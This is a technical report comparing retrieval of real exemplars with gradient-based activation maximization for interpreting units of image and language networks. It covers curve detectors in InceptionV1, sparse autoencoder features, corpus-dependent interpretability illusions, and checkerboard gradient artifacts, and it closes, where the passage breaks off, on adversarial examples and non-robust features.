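# Optimized Inputs and Real Examples as Evidence of What a Network Unit Responds To

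## Two ways to find out what a unit responds to

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "school bus", by passing numbers through a series of layers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rules these layers follow by adjusting millions of numerical weights until the outputs are right. This produces no description of what the individual parts of the network do, so researchers commonly study a part by looking at inputs that make it respond strongly. They can search a collection of real images for the ones that produce the strongest response, or they can start from random noise and alter the pixels step by step until the response is strong.

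The approach has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain angles and positions. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) presents the study of artificial networks as a continuation of that work. An artificial network is much easier to study than a cat, because an experimenter can show it a million images and calculate how a small change to any pixel would change the response of any part.

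### InceptionV1 and ImageNet

Much of the evidence on the two methods comes from one network and one set of photographs. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described the network in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. They had entered it in an image recognition contest as GoogLeNet, but later work usually calls it InceptionV1. It takes a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, passes it through 22 layers of weights and outputs a probability for each of 1,000 object classes. Seven versions working together won the 2014 classification contest with a top-5 error of 6.67%, which is the share of test images for which the correct class was not among the five highest guesses. A single version, run once on each image, had a top-5 error of 10.07%.

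The photographs come from ImageNet, a collection of 14,197,122 labeled images. The contest used a subset of 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The organizers gathered the pictures from Flickr and other search engines and paid people online to check the labels. Dog breeds make up 120 of the subset's 1,000 classes, so it is not a neutral sample of the visible world, and a search through it can only return images it contains.

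### Units and their activations

In this report, a *unit* is whatever part of a network is under study, and its *activation* $a(x)$ is the number it outputs for an input $x$. The simplest unit is a neuron, which multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its weights, then adds up the results and a constant. In networks like InceptionV1, it then replaces a negative total with zero. A neuron "fires" when the total is positive.

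Image networks apply the same weights at many places in the picture, so a pattern can produce a response wherever it appears. The grid of activations from one set of weights is called a *channel*. Layer 3b of InceptionV1, for example, outputs 480 channels, each a 28 by 28 grid, for a total of 376,320 neurons. To treat a channel as one unit, researchers reduce its grid to a single number, such as the average or maximum activation.

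Channel 379 of that layer fires on curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found that it fires in about 11% of cases across the dataset, most strongly for arcs of one orientation and more weakly for arcs that are too flat or slightly turned. Many of the photographs that activate it most show clocks, so someone who saw only those photographs might conclude that the channel detects clocks. The image that Cammarata and colleagues obtained by optimization shows a curve with contrasting colors on its two sides, and no clock. They repeated the optimization with an added reward for making several images differ, and still got curves.

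A unit can be a single neuron, a channel, or a direction in *activation space*. For a layer with $n$ neurons, this space has $n$ dimensions, each neuron is one axis, and the layer's outputs are a point. A *direction* is a weighted combination of neurons. If $f(x)$ is the list of the layer's outputs and $v$ is the direction, the activation is the dot product $f(x)\cdot v$. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) combined a neuron for black-and-white pictures with one for mosaics and obtained an image of a black-and-white mosaic. In their experience, random directions also often looked meaningful, but less often than single neurons did.

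Another drawback of studying single neurons is that many respond to several unrelated things. To get around this, researchers train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*. It reconstructs a layer's list of activations $h$ as $Wz + b$, where $b$ is a constant and only a few of the numbers in $z$ are nonzero. Each position $k$ in $z$ is a *sparse autoencoder feature* with activation $z_k$. The matching column of $W$ is the feature's decoder direction, the direction in activation space along which the feature pushes the reconstruction. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, report that the common way to interpret such features in vision models is still to retrieve the images or image regions that activate them most strongly.

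Both methods also apply to these newer units, because a feature's activation is a number that depends on the input. *SALVE* (2025) applies the optimization method to sparse autoencoder features, starting from noise as earlier work did for neurons. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) studies a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise in many steps. The two methods agree for one of the features it examines. The feature's dataset examples contain human figures, and so do its optimized images at two of the three stages where it is most active. At the third stage, the optimization produced plain images with nothing to interpret.

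### One problem over two sets

Let $D$ be a finite dataset and $\mathcal{X}$ the set of all possible images of the right size. With the network's weights held fixed, the two searches are

$$x_D = \arg\max_{x \in D} a(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_{\mathcal{X}} = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} a(x),$$

where "arg max" stands for the input at which $a(x)$ is largest. The formulas differ only in the set under the "max", but the sets differ enormously in size. For InceptionV1 an image is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If each can take 256 values, the count of possible images has more than 362,000 digits, against the seven digits of the ImageNet training set.

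A computer can therefore evaluate $a(x)$ for every member of $D$ and sort the results, which is certain to find the images in $D$ that activate the unit most. The result is a ranked list of real images, called the unit's *natural exemplars*, and researchers often look at the top nine. Because these photographs were not made to study the unit, each contains a great deal besides whatever caused the activation. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch. One cannot tell from the picture whether the bird or the branch caused the response.

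Nobody can enumerate $\mathcal{X}$, so *activation maximization* starts at one point, usually random noise, and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the activation. Each run typically returns a single *optimized image*, which much of the literature calls a feature visualization. Since $D$ lies inside $\mathcal{X}$, the maximum over $\mathcal{X}$ is at least as high as the maximum over $D$. The procedure may not find the maximum over $\mathcal{X}$, because it climbs to a nearby peak and a higher one may exist elsewhere.

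### The proposal of 2009

The optimization method goes back to a technical report from the Université de Montréal. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, began with retrieval and listed its difficulties: how many examples to keep for each unit, how to combine them, and how to tell which parts of an example had contributed to the activation. They then remarked that confining the search to the training or test set had been a needless restriction. Their alternative was to look for

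$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert = \rho} a(x),$$

the input that activates the unit most among all inputs of a fixed overall magnitude $\rho$, which they set to the average magnitude of the training examples. They named the technique activation maximization.

A unit in the first layer shows why the limit on magnitude matters. Before any further operation, its activation is, apart from a constant, $w \cdot x$, the dot product of its weights and the input. Doubling every pixel value doubles that product, so without a limit there is no maximum. With the limit, the solution is $x^* = \rho\, w / \lVert w \rVert$, a scaled copy of the unit's weights. No such formula exists for higher layers, so Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent. They did not require pixel values to stay within the range of real images, and when they tried this on handwritten digits, the results were worse. The original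 method therefore had one constraint, the limit on magnitude, which was loose enough that the search could produce inputs that were not valid images.

Erhan and colleagues trained small networks without labels on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural images of 12 by 12. They ran the procedure from nine random starting points for each unit and were surprised that most runs ended at roughly the same pattern. The pattern found for one unit mostly did not activate the others strongly. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the runs no longer settled on one pattern. They suspected that the method had worked because their images were so simple.

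*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the method to convolutional networks that classify photographs. The 2009 argument has changed little since. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, repeat the point about the needless restriction and apply the optimization to convolutional networks and to a vision transformer, which relates patches of an image to one another instead of sliding fixed weights across it.

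### From weak to strong constraint

Without much constraint, optimization on larger images tends to produce what looks to people like noise. Most work on the method has therefore been about adding constraints, and Olah and colleagues arranged these on a single scale. Nguyen and colleagues give the general form as

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} \left( a(x) - R(x) \right),$$

where $R$, the *regularizer*, is large for images of an unwanted kind. If $R$ is zero everywhere, nothing restrains the search. If $R$ is zero for the images in a dataset and infinite for all others, the formula turns back into retrieval. Seen this way, a natural exemplar is an optimized image under the strictest constraint possible.

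Olah and colleagues place three families of methods between these ends. Penalties on pixel-scale variation are nearest to the unconstrained end and make the image smoother. Random transformations come next. The procedure shifts, turns or rescales the image slightly at every step, so only patterns that survive these changes can build up. This changes the procedure rather than adding a term $R$, but it serves the same purpose. Learned priors are closest to real data. They use a separate model of what photographs look like to confine the search to realistic images.

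Olah and colleagues describe a tradeoff along this scale. Weak constraint "avoids misleading correlations, but is less connected to real use", while strong constraint gives more realistic images but risks such correlations. In photographs of clocks, for example, arcs of a certain shape appear together with dials, hands and numerals, so retrieved examples contain all of them. Optimization from noise should produce a dial only if a dial raises the activation. On this argument, an optimized image separates the causes of a unit's activation from things that accompany them. A learned prior weakens this separation because the prior may add the dial, and they concede that it can then be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior.

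Dataset examples also show which inputs activate a unit weakly or moderately, as well as strongly, whereas optimization generally yields one extreme case. Cammarata and colleagues accept the causal argument for their curve channel but still hold that nothing replaces looking at its responses to real images. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which applies sparse autoencoders to the same network, similarly uses dataset examples to study behavior on ordinary inputs and optimized images to isolate causes.

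Recent results support the concern about correlations in real examples. Gu and colleagues showed a language model the images that most activate a sparse autoencoder feature, with the active regions marked, and asked it which of two new images would activate the feature more. On photographs of North American birds, with features from the vision model DINOv3, it was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they added images that activate the feature weakly, accuracy rose to 73.0%. On ImageNet, whose classes are easier to tell apart, the gain was smaller, from 74.7% to 76.9%. So the top images alone leave a feature's meaning somewhat ambiguous, and adding real images that activate it weakly reduces the ambiguity. Gu and colleagues did not test optimized images, and their judge was a model, so the result is only weak evidence about whether optimized images would help a person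 more.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the choice in terms of probability. They require an explanation to activate the unit strongly while staying close to the *natural image distribution*, from which real images are taken to come. They make the familiar objection that optimized images can fall far outside this distribution. Their objection to retrieval differs from the 2017 one about correlations. Strong activations are rare, so many of the images above any cutoff are only just above it, and a small change in the cutoff can replace much of the evidence. Retrieval may well have both problems, and a larger dataset would not obviously remove the correlations.

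Olah and colleagues' proposed trade-off remains an empirical claim. They supported it with side-by-side pictures for selected neurons but did not measure how often either kind of image misleads. An optimized image might show a real cause of high activation that matters little when the network processes photographs. People might also find photographs a better guide to a unit's behavior, even though photographs include features that are only correlated with high activation. Later researchers tested this directly.

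## Retrieving the real inputs that activate a unit most

Retrieval requires a trained network, a collection of real inputs and enough computing time to run the network on all of them. The researcher makes several choices, and someone who sees only the resulting row of nine photographs cannot tell what they were.

### From a corpus to a row of pictures

The researcher first chooses a *corpus*, the collection of inputs to search, which for image networks is commonly ImageNet. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting units that respond to several unrelated things, points out that the choice of corpus determines which concepts the search can find.

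With its weights fixed, the network then processes every input in the corpus. A single pass yields the activations of all units, so scanning the 1.28 million ImageNet training images takes little more computation for thousands of units than for one. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point about sparse autoencoder features in language models, where a full scan is worthwhile for many features but wasteful for only a few.

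A channel outputs a grid of activations for each image, so the researcher has to decide what to rank. In *DUNE*, each candidate is an image paired with a location in it, and the method keeps the $k$ pairs with the highest activation. A photograph full of curves could then take several of the $k$ places for a curve channel, unless the researcher allows each photograph only once. Alternatively, the researcher can reduce each grid to one number and rank whole images. A larger $k$ adds inputs with weaker activations and often makes the set more varied.

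In the last step, the researcher crops or marks the part of each image that produced the activation. In a convolutional network, the neuron at one grid position depends only on a limited patch of the image, so cropping to that patch removes pixels that cannot have affected the activation. In higher layers, the patch may cover most of the image, so the crop removes very little. This step is harder in a vision transformer because the activation at one patch can depend on every other patch. In both kinds of network, marking a region doesn't show what within it caused the activation. If the region contains both the bird and the branch, the ambiguity that Nguyen and colleagues described remains.

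### Mean or maximum

The two usual ways to reduce a channel's grid are to take its mean or its maximum. For a grid of 28 by 28 positions with activations $a_{ij}(x)$, these are

$$a_{\text{mean}}(x) = \frac{1}{784}\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad a_{\max}(x) = \max_{i,j} a_{ij}(x).$$

The maximum and the mean can rank the same images in opposite orders. Suppose a photograph of a clock activates a curve channel at 30 in four of its 784 positions and at zero in the rest. Its maximum is 30 and its mean is 120/784, or about 0.15. A photograph of a woven basket activates the channel at 3 in 400 positions and at zero in the rest. Its maximum is 3, a tenth of the clock's, but its mean is 1,200/784, or about 1.5, which is ten times the clock's.

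Ranking images by maximum activation generally favors those with one strong instance of a pattern, while ranking by mean activation favors those that repeat a pattern across the whole frame. Someone who used the mean might therefore mistake a unit for a texture detector when a single instance of the pattern activates it far more strongly.

The same choice arises in optimization. Most images in *Feature Visualization* are optimized to activate a whole channel rather than a neuron at one position, and these images tend to fill with copies of the pattern. A comparison between optimized images and photographs should use the same reduction for both, because a difference caused by the reduction could otherwise look like a difference between the methods.

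### Real inputs at every level of activation

Retrieved inputs show activation values that the unit reaches on real data. If the corpus resembles the data the network will process in use, the researcher also learns how often and how strongly the unit fires, which an optimized image doesn't show.

Photographs can also correct a reading of an optimized image. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose optimized image showed a pair of eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Further optimized images, made to differ from one another, suggested fur texture instead, and some had no eyes. The photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this. One showed a spoon whose texture and color resembled dog fur, which would be hard to explain if the unit detected heads.

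Most searches keep only the top-ranked inputs, which show a very small part of what a unit does. The curve channel of InceptionV1 fires in about 11% of cases, but a search that keeps nine photographs keeps only 0.0007% of the ImageNet training set. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, such a search draws from the natural image distribution truncated at a high cutoff.

A researcher who has scanned the corpus can also sample inputs that activate the unit less strongly. A random draw from all inputs that activate the unit will contain mostly weak activations, because strong ones are rare. Dividing the range from zero to the highest activation into bands and drawing some inputs from each guarantees examples from the middle of the range.

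These schemes lead to different descriptions. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier experiments by Paulo and colleagues in which a language model described sparse autoencoder features from examples. The model wrote concise, specific descriptions when it saw only the top examples, but they missed much of what activated the feature. Random sampling gave descriptions that covered more kinds of context, while sampling from bands could make them too broad. Gu and colleagues found in their birds experiment that adding weakly activating images improved predictions, a result that supports the wider sample. The better scheme probably depends on the question, with top examples suited to learning what a unit responds to best and a banded sample to learning what a moderate activation means.

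### Features that occur together

Retrieval has more trouble with features of the world that tend to appear together. Suppose that a unit reads only eyes, and that 95% of the images with eyes in the corpus also show a face. If nine exemplars were independent draws from the images with eyes, the probability that all nine show a face would be

$$0.95^9 \approx 0.63.$$

So in about 63% of cases, a person would see nine faces and no evidence against the conclusion that the unit detects faces. In most of the other cases, only one picture would lack a face, and the person could easily dismiss it as an oddity.

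More exemplars help, but the number needed depends on how often the two features occur together. If 95% of the images with eyes show a face, a researcher needs 59 independent exemplars for a 95% chance of seeing at least one without a face. If 99.9% do, the number rises to almost 3,000.

The search ranks real inputs by activation, so the top nine are not independent draws from the corpus. If eyes are larger and sharper in portraits than elsewhere, faces will be even more common among the top nine than in the corpus. But if extreme close-ups of a single eye activate the unit most, the top nine may contain no faces, and it will be obvious that the unit responds to eyes. The figure of 63% illustrates the problem and does not estimate how often it occurs.

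If two features always occur together in the corpus, exemplars cannot show which one a unit responds to. For example, if every image with eyes also shows a face, and vice versa, a unit that fires for eyes and a unit that fires for faces can have identical activations on the whole corpus. Adding more exemplars from the corpus, including ones that activate the unit less strongly, would not distinguish the two units.

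Sparse autoencoders do not remove this difficulty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in an autoencoder's training activations, no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. If directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ are always active together and in the same proportion, a single feature with direction $d_1 + d_2$ reconstructs the activations equally well. It also uses one active feature instead of two, which the training rewards.

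### Whether optimization separates causes from correlates

Olah and colleagues' argument that optimization separates causes from correlates applies to eyes and faces. If the unit responds only to eyes, changing the pixels where a mouth would go doesn't affect its activation, so nothing pushes the search to draw a mouth there.

For this to hold, everything recognizable in the optimized image must be there because it raises the activation. A learned prior can break this condition by adding a face or the dial of a clock. Simpler methods can also break it. *Feature Visualization* reports that a term rewarding differences between several optimized images can cause unrelated things, such as eyes, to appear in them.

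The search must also find a cause that activates the unit in photographs. An unconstrained search produces noise-like patterns that, according to Olah and colleagues, activate units in ways that do not occur in real life. These patterns do cause activation, but they do not help decide whether a unit responds to eyes or to faces. The argument therefore needs a constraint strong enough to exclude them and weak enough to add nothing of its own, and it is not obvious that one exists for every unit.

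A feature's absence from the optimized image is also not enough to infer that the feature is irrelevant to the unit. An image with eyes and no mouth shows that the unit can respond strongly without a mouth, but not that mouths have no effect. Another run might end at a different peak where mouths do affect the response, particularly if the unit responds to several kinds of input.

Cause and correlate may be harder to separate inside a network than in the example. The network learned from photographs in which eyes appear with the rest of the face, and training may have given the unit positive weights for both. A mouth would then be a cause of the activation, even though a person who had concluded that the unit responds to eyes would call it a correlate. The mouth would belong in the optimized image, and the photographs of faces would not have been misleading.

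A more direct test is to alter a real photograph, for instance by covering the eyes or the rest of the face, and measure the change in activation. Researchers have since used such occlusion to test the causal claim.

### Inputs that the corpus lacks

Nguyen and colleagues point out that many informative images may not exist in a given dataset, so searching it cannot return them.

Van der Ben and colleagues sampled 300 sparse autoencoder features from Pythia-160M, a small language model, and searched four corpora for text that activated them: the Pile (a mixture of many sources, on which the autoencoder had trained), C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia, and source code from GitHub. The Pile contained at least one activating example for 258 features, and Wikipedia for 215. Every feature that fired on any of the other corpora also fired on the Pile. A researcher who searched only Wikipedia might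 therefore have concluded that 43 features did nothing, although they fired on the Pile.

Only 143 features had at least ten activating examples in the Pile. For the other 115, a "top ten" list would include every activating example in the corpus, however weak. Each corpus was small, with 10,000 sequences of 32 *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. Larger corpora would provide ten examples for many of these features, though those that respond to rare inputs might still have too few.

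Liu and colleagues inserted every token in a model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and recorded how strongly each one activated the feature. This search doesn't rely on a corpus, so it covers even tokens that never occur in a given one.

Corpus examples were still the better starting point. Liu and colleagues had a language model describe 100 features of another model, Gemma 2. For each description, the language model then wrote text that should activate the feature and similar text that should not. They combined the success rates on the two kinds of text into a score out of 100. Descriptions based on stored corpus examples scored 82.1 at first, against 72.7 for descriptions based on the template. After an automated agent revised both, the scores were 91.4 and 88.5. A template with one varying token probably misses features that depend on a longer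 context, which real text supplies.

### One unit, several corpora

An incomplete corpus can also mislead researchers about a unit that fires on it often. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) documented this for neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The questions from the website Quora that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event. In the top sentences from novels, characters took things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each list on its own looked like good evidence that the neuron had a simple meaning.

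Bolukbasi and colleagues asked annotators to look for a pattern in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were top-ranked or random. Two annotators judged each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of the sets from random directions in activation space and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four corpora, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns. A clear pattern among the top ten sentences was weak evidence that a neuron had a particular meaning, because random directions produced one about as often.

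Their explanation is mostly geometric. Sentences from the four corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and within each region similar sentences lie close together. The ten sentences farthest along almost any direction therefore tend to be near one another and share a topic. A few unusual sentences also appear in many of the top-ten lists. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The effect persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed these outliers.

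Results were more stable across the full range of activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single corpus, but for only 1.9% in all four corpora. The rates expected by chance were 1.7% in one corpus and far less in all four. Some of what a neuron responds to therefore carries over between corpora, but much less than results from a single corpus would suggest.

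Sparse autoencoder features can have the same problem, even though researchers train them to get units with a single meaning. Van der Ben and colleagues gave a language model the ten top examples of each Pythia feature from each corpus and asked for a description. The results for two of the features are below.

| Corpus | Feature 3070 | Feature 7223 |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Products, services or technical processes | Species of bacteria, often in connection with infection |
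| C4 | Promotional text about businesses and products | Diseases, viruses and bacteria |
| Wikipedia | Disclosures, revelations or directives | Diseases, infections and medical conditions |
| GitHub code | Comments in assembly language | Computer viruses |

The descriptions of feature 7223 are easy to reconcile. As van der Ben and colleagues suggest, the feature may represent infection in a broad sense, and each corpus shows only part of it. The descriptions of feature 3070 are harder to reconcile, because nothing obvious connects products, disclosures and comments in code. The Wikipedia description of this feature was also less accurate. When a second model used each description to predict activations on text from the corpus it came from, the correlation with the true values was 0.81 for the Pile and 0.44 for Wikipedia.

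The change of corpus may not account for all of this. Van der Ben and colleagues also drew ten examples at random from the top 100 within the Pile and repeated this five times. For one feature, the descriptions ranged from sections of academic papers to technical questions on forums, although the corpus had not changed. Changing the model that wrote the descriptions altered them almost as much as changing the corpus did. The average similarity was 0.853 between models and 0.841 between corpora, where identical texts score 1. The features in the table were also chosen as illustrations, so they show that a feature's apparent meaning can change when the corpus does, as the BERT study had found with human readers, but not how often this happens for sparse autoencoder features.

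A mixed corpus offers some protection. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile for this reason, and each set of top examples came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets. The illusion could still arise, as the paper notes, if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. The BERT results suggest that this is common. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten sentences in two corpora, the activation ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other, so a merged top ten would hide the other corpus's pattern. Searching each corpus separately keeps both patterns visible.

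## Gradient ascent on an image and the noise it produces

Each run of activation maximization begins with a starting image $x_0$, usually random noise. The network processes the image and outputs the activation $a(x_0)$, a calculation known as the forward pass. The backward pass then works back from the unit to the pixels, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus. It yields the *gradient*, a list with one entry for every number in the image. Each entry gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that number increased. The update rule is

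$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Pixel values with a positive gradient go up, those with a negative gradient go down, and the cycle starts again with the new image. Training a network uses the same backward pass, but it changes the weights and leaves the images alone.

Nguyen and colleagues give two stopping rules, which are to stop when the activation reaches a chosen threshold or after a set number of steps. Zhu and Cangelosi used 1,000 steps for all their images. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass, that is equivalent to 2,000 forward passes for one image of one unit. A scan of the ImageNet training set takes 1.28 million forward passes but covers every unit, so it takes less compute than optimization for studying more than about 640 units.

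The ascent can also fail to start. A neuron that replaces negative totals with zero outputs zero for a wide range of images. Its gradient there is also zero, so an ascent that starts from one of these images never changes it. Maximizing the total instead of the output avoids this.

### What to maximize

The algorithm works for any number that the network calculates from the image. *Feature Visualization* lists the usual choices:

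| Objective | Quantity to raise | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | Activation at one grid position | Changes only the patch that this position depends on |
| Channel | Activations of the whole grid | Repeats the pattern across the frame |
| Layer ("DeepDream") | Sum of the squares of all activations in a layer | Exaggerates whatever already activates the layer |
| Class score | $z_k$, the network's evidence for class $k$ | Adds evidence for the class |
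| Class probability | $p_k$, calculated from all the scores | Adds evidence for the class or removes evidence for others |

The last two objectives look similar but can give different images. A classifier first calculates a score $z_k$ for each class, also called a logit, and then converts the scores to probabilities with the *softmax* function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives "bell pepper" a score of 5 and every other class a score of 0. The probability of "bell pepper" is then about 13%. Raising its score to 10 increases the probability to 96%. Leaving its score at 5 and lowering the other 999 scores to −5 has the same effect, because the probability depends only on the differences between scores. Gradient ascent on the probability may therefore produce an image that contains no more evidence of a bell pepper than before, only less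 evidence of the other classes.

In the experience of *Feature Visualization*, class scores give better-looking images than probabilities. It offers suppression of the other classes as the standard explanation, and adds another, that the softmax function makes the ascent harder. The gradient of the probability is

$$\nabla p_k = p_k \Big( \nabla z_k - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j \Big),$$

so it is tiny when the ascent starts from noise and $p_k$ is close to zero. Maximizing the logarithm of the probability removes the factor $p_k$ in front. *Feature Visualization* found this no better than maximizing the probability itself, which counts somewhat against the second explanation.

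Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimized for the "hartebeest" score is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike, and may not show what is particular to hartebeests. They recommend applying softmax across a layer and maximizing the result, or its logarithm, to find an image that activates one unit and not its neighbors. Maximizing the class score is better for finding what raises a unit's activation, while maximizing the softmax probability is better for finding what distinguishes the unit from others.

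### Images that mean nothing to a viewer

Gradient ascent on the pixels with any of these objectives usually produces noise unless further constraints are added. Nguyen and colleagues show this for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an image classifier like InceptionV1. The network classifies the final image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine, colorful speckle. Such *high-frequency patterns* vary sharply from one pixel to the next, whereas most variation in photographs is gradual.

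*Feature Visualization* reports that carefully tuning the step size does not remove the noise. A long enough run tends to bring out some of what the unit detects in photographs, but the noise dominates the image. Newer kinds of unit, such as directions in a network's activation space, have the same problem. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied directions in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, that were meant to represent concepts such as "car". They report that optimizing an image for such a direction alone often produces high-frequency artifacts, so they randomly changed the image after each step to suppress them.

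### How a stride puts a grid into the gradient

Part of the noise comes from the way convolutional networks shrink an image. Many layers have a *stride* of 2, meaning they apply their weights at every second position. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) explain in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* how this produces a regular pattern in the gradient.

When a convolution 3 pixels wide moves along a single row of pixels with a stride of 2, the first output depends on pixels 0, 1 and 2, the second on pixels 2, 3 and 4, and the third on pixels 4, 5 and 6. Pixel 1 therefore feeds one output, pixel 2 feeds two, pixel 3 feeds one, and so on. In two dimensions the counts for rows and columns multiply, so a pixel feeds one, two or four outputs.

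In the backward pass, a pixel's gradient is the sum of the contributions from all the outputs it feeds. If every weight is 1 and the objective is the sum of the outputs, the gradient simply equals the number of outputs. For a block of 4 by 4 pixels starting at row 1 and column 1, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 & 4 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Ten steps of size 0.01 from a uniform gray image raise some pixels by 0.1, others by 0.2 and others by 0.4. The objective in this example measures only brightness, but the optimized image shows a grid of bright dots.

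The grid correctly reflects how the network calculates, since a pixel that feeds four outputs affects their sum four times as much as a pixel that feeds one. By Erhan and colleagues' formula for a unit in the first layer, the grid even has the highest activation of all images of its magnitude. But its pattern comes from the spacing of the filters, not from anything in the training images.

Unlike this example, real networks learn their weights, and in principle they could learn weights that even out the overlap. Odena and colleagues found that image-generating networks, which use the same operation in their forward pass to enlarge a picture, struggle to do this completely. The unevenness also depends on the width of the filter. It is milder in the first layer of InceptionV1, where filters are 7 pixels wide with a stride of 2 and each pixel away from the border feeds 9, 12 or 16 outputs.

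The gradient can be uneven even when the filter's positions overlap evenly. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) describes a filter 2 pixels wide with a stride of 2, so that each pixel feeds exactly one output. Three of the filter's weights are 1 and the fourth is −1. On a uniform image, the gradient is 1 at three of every four pixels and −1 at the fourth, which again forms a regular pattern. ResNet-50 contains filters that skip pixels because they are 1 pixel wide with a stride of 2. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that only a quarter of the positions receive any gradient through such a layer.

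*Max pooling*, another way to shrink an image, keeps only the largest activation in each small window. In the backward pass, the gradient goes only to the position of that activation, which varies irregularly from window to window. Odena and colleagues attributed the less orderly part of the noise to max pooling. An experiment in *Saliency strikes back* (2023) supports this explanation. Replacing max pooling with average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over the window, reduced the high-frequency variation in the gradients.

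Strides and pooling probably don't fully explain these patterns. *Feature Visualization* calls them an important part of the cause but reports only a partial understanding of why the patterns form. Later results from networks with identical layers but different training also suggest that something else contributes.

### The same ascent from a photograph

If the ascent starts from a photograph instead of noise, it can produce an *adversarial example*, an image that looks unchanged to a person but the network classifies as something else. Nguyen and colleagues cite a case in which a network labels a slightly altered picture of a school bus "ostrich". The ascent maximizes the score or probability of the wrong class while keeping the change to the photograph small.

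A simple calculation shows why small changes can be enough. Suppose the gradient of a class score has a magnitude of 0.01 at each of the 150,528 numbers in an image, and the attack moves every number by 1/255 of its range, one brightness level, in the direction that raises the score. If the gradient stays about the same along the way, the score rises by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \frac{1}{255} \approx 5.9.$$

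When the directions are random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical change is only about 0.015. Ordinary camera noise therefore has almost no effect, but a similar-looking pattern that follows the gradient can change the label. Gradient ascent finds such patterns because it moves in the direction of steepest increase.

The similarity raises the question of what the noise in an optimized image means. *Feature Visualization* treats this noise as a kind of cheating that anyone studying how a network handles photographs has to get past. Researchers working on adversarial examples soon argued for the opposite view.

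### Patterns that predict the class

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of these patterns are real regularities in photographs, which people don't notice. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. For two classes labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

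$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] > 0.$$

A *non-robust feature* helps to classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse it with a change to the image too small to see. Training rewards a classifier for correct answers, whether or not people can recognize the features it uses.

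To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabeled it with that class. The new dataset looked mislabeled to a person, with photographs of dogs labeled "frog" or "truck". The researchers trained new networks on these images and tested them on unmodified, correctly labeled photographs. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which merges some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dogs and fish.

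| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

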